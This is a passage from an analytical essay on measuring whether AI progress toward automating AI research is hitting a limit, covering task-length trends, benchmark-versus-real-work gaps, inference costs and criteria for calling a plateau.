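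That could be a warning or a delay, because an idea that an agent helps to develop in July may not reach a finished model until months later. OpenAI's staff value the help. In a survey, the median researcher would have given up 40% of the team's headcount to keep the best coding agents for three months. If that is an even trade, the remaining 60% with agents are as productive as the full team without them, a gain of about 1.7 times. This is still a guess by staff, but it may be harder to exaggerate than an estimate of productivity because they had to say how much of something valuable they would give up.

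People still step in on most long tasks, and agents still do little high-level planning. OpenAI measures planning by its share of the text that agents produce. This is a poor indicator because choosing a project takes a few sentences while writing its code takes thousands of lines, so planning would be a tiny fraction of the text even if agents made every decision. A better measure would be how often people overrule an agent's choice of experiment, and whether they turn out to be right.

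Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, breaks the feedback between AI and AI research into stages that can fail separately. A more capable model supplies more research labour, the labour increases total research effort, and the effort produces a more capable model. Davidson thinks AI now supplies much more labour than he had expected for a given level of capability. He also thinks a doubling of speed rules out the possibility that shortages of compute for experiments would limit progress immediately. They could still limit it later. A limit in the methods would weaken the supply of labour, because new models would stop taking over new kinds of work. A chip shortage would leave plenty of labour but too little compute for experiments.

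According to Naam, the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of Anthropic's acceleration. This finding and METR's report can both be right, because METR ruled out faster growth only in training compute, and Anthropic also buys chips for experiments and for running its agents, and hires staff. If those inputs grew faster than before, the 48 points that now seem to come from a tenfold increase in spending are an overestimate. If total inputs had grown eightfold a year, for instance, the figure would be 29 / 0.9 ≈ 32 points, not far above the old 25.

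### Real tasks and test tasks

Lee notes that benchmark tasks are tidy, while real tasks depend on other people and their goals can change halfway through. In one example from METR's *Notes*, a series of short research updates, maintainers of software projects would have rejected about half of the AI-written code changes that passed the automatic tests of SWE-bench Verified. In November, Epoch AI gave six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, tasks from its own staff's work. None of the models met the standard it expects of an employee.

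Naam made the most detailed case that the gap is growing. He compared benchmarks and forecasts of the length of task that AI completes with 80% success to figures from inside the companies. METR's chart put Claude Mythos Preview at 4 hours in early 2026. Inside Google, the figure for real work was about 9 minutes, and inside OpenAI it was about 16 minutes, after Naam adjusted it upwards for vague requests and faulty tools. Extrapolating benchmark trends would give tasks 41 times as long at Google and 33 times as long at OpenAI. The forecast in the original *AI 2027* scenario was too high by a factor of more than 100.

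In *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think*, Hanania used Naam's chart against a critic who argued that rapid exponential growth in METR's task lengths, Epoch AI's index and RE-Bench implies short timelines. The critic's argument depends on test scores continuing to translate into useful work, which Naam disputes.

METR's way of timing tasks explains part of the gap. It uses the time a skilled programmer new to the project would take, and an expert on that project might be up to ten times faster. A full tenfold adjustment would reduce the gaps at OpenAI and Google to a factor of three or four. Naam accepts that such differences matter less when growth is exponential, since even a hundredfold gap is only about seven doublings. If task lengths double every four months, that would delay a forecast by a little over two years. His more serious claim is that real task lengths are also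 growing more slowly.

OpenAI's own success rates allow a rough check. METR estimates task lengths by fitting an S-shaped curve to success rate against the logarithm of task length. The same kind of curve can be drawn through OpenAI's two published rates, using 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the typical lengths of the two groups of tasks.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on two-to-four-hour tasks | 23% | 46% |
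| Success on four-to-eight-hour tasks | 13% | 35% |
| Task length at 50% success (calculated) | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| Task length at 80% success (calculated) | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

At 50% success, task length grew 2.6-fold in seven months, doubling every five months, which is close to the pace on METR's chart. At 80% success it hardly changed, so Naam and his critics may be describing different parts of the same curve. The 80% lengths are less reliable because they are far shorter than the tasks used to calculate them, but the October figure agrees with Naam's.

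Agents are getting much better at long tasks but still fail about one short task in five. These failures seem to depend on something other than length, such as misunderstanding a request. Full automation needs high reliability, so the task length at which agents succeed 80% of the time matters more for Clark's question than the length at which they succeed 50% of the time. If the 80% length stayed near 15 minutes through 2028 while the 50% length reached days, that would be good evidence that current methods lack something research needs.

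OpenAI cautions that staff may give models different tasks as the models improve. A researcher who used to ask an agent to fix a typing error might now ask for a subtle change that takes a person the same 15 minutes. The success rate for 15-minute tasks could then stay level even though the agents had improved. Naam's evidence for slow growth also comes only from OpenAI, since Google published figures for a single period. Testing every new model on the same private set of real tasks would show whether progress had slowed. Epoch AI's test of staff work could serve this purpose if Epoch repeated it without changing the tasks.

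### What each gain costs

Companies can also keep a curve rising without improving their methods by spending more computing power on each answer, until the cost becomes too high. In a comment on Redwood Research's *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling*, a reader proposes checking for this by comparing how fast the cost of running the AI doubles with how fast task length doubles.

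Suppose the length of the longest tasks an AI can complete doubles every four months. If the cost of those tasks also doubles every four months, an hour's worth of work always costs the same, and the trend can continue as long as customers have longer tasks to pay for. If the cost doubles every two months, the price of an hour's worth of work doubles every four months. Starting from $5, it would pass a human researcher's hourly rate of $150 after about 20 months. Task length would still be rising, but nobody would choose the AI for the longest tasks.

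Spending on agents at OpenAI is rising fast enough that it is worth checking whether the same task is getting more expensive. The median researcher's agents cost $1,500 a day in September and $2,400 in October, at the prices OpenAI charges customers. At that rate the bill would be roughly 300 times higher within a year, so the growth has to slow. Much of the increase pays for more tasks at once. By mid-October more than two-thirds of researchers were running at least four agents simultaneously, and over a tenth were running at least 16. Running more tasks would not indicate a limit unless the price of the same task was also rising.

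The cost should also include failed attempts. METR's expenditure horizon, which compares what people and agents spend to get the same improvement, counts them for both. The NanoGPT contestants METR interviewed had spent most of their time on ideas that did not work. If each new improvement cost ten times as much as the last for both people and agents, the contest would be running out of improvements, but if the cost rose only for agents, the agents would be missing something.

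Tests that developers have hardly trained for, such as WeirdML, can reveal a limit that does not show up in other measures. Epoch AI found steady progress on WeirdML, without the acceleration seen elsewhere. This suggests a one-time boost in the skills developers train for, on top of slower general progress. If WeirdML scores stopped rising while scores on those trained skills climbed, the general progress would have ended.

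OpenAI's account of pretraining is evidence of transfer in the other direction. The company says nobody could have predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss, and the mathematical results came after it switched to a model with lower loss. Mowshowitz accepts the account but questions whether lower loss was the cause, since everything about the models was improving at the same time. A cleaner experiment would apply identical reinforcement learning to two base models with different losses, then test both on unfamiliar tasks.

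### When to call it a limit

At the end of 2026, none of the five measurements shows a paradigm limit. Loss is falling, AI's share of research is rising, and gains per dollar have held steady or improved. The most worrying measurement is the 80% task length inside OpenAI, but the data for it covers only seven months.

A forecaster could decide now to call a limit when four conditions are met. Spending on research and training must still be at least doubling each year, with no pause or ban in force. Gains on an index of fresh tests must have fallen below 8 points for each tenfold increase in spending, about a third of the 25 points Anthropic was getting before late 2025. The length of real tasks that AI completes half the time must have stopped growing. At least two leading companies with different training recipes must show the same pattern, because one company can make a mistake that lasts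 for years, as OpenAI seems to have done with pretraining.

If spending grew threefold a year and the index rose by 4 points, each tenfold increase in spending would have added 4 / 0.48 ≈ 8 points. If spending grew by only a third, the same 4-point rise would mean 32 points for each tenfold increase, and the methods would be fine.

These conditions should hold for about 18 months before anyone concludes that there is a limit. It takes most of a year just to confirm that the pace has halved. The remaining time allows for one more generation of pretraining, to check that the problem was not a single failed run. That generation would take about five or six months, based on gw's estimate of the gap between OpenAI's last two. A plateau in one component is not enough to show a limit, however long it lasts. OpenAI's loss was nearly flat for almost three years, although neither pretraining nor AI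 progress had reached a limit.

Under this rule, the readings would have to go flat by about the middle of 2027 for anyone to declare a limit when Clark's deadline passes. If they went flat in the autumn of 2028 and the deadline was missed, nobody could tell a limit from a slowdown until 2030.

The rule would not detect a narrower flaw, in which loss and test scores keep improving but people still make the same research decisions and correct the same proportion of short tasks. If that lasted 18 months while spending on agents kept growing, it would be fair to say that current methods could not automate research, even though AI was still progressing. Clark would then be right about a flaw but wrong that progress had to wait for human invention.

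Several flat measurements are also weaker evidence of a paradigm limit if they share a cause, since a funding crash could flatten them all at once. If each of the five were three times as likely under a limit as under the alternatives, treating them as independent would favour a limit by 243 to 1, which overstates the evidence. Dividing each measurement by inputs removes much of this problem, but it requires figures that companies rarely publish. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft have now released pretraining losses, but none has published the compute behind each one. Outside evaluators with the kind of access METR had at Anthropic could calculate the ratios and publish only those.
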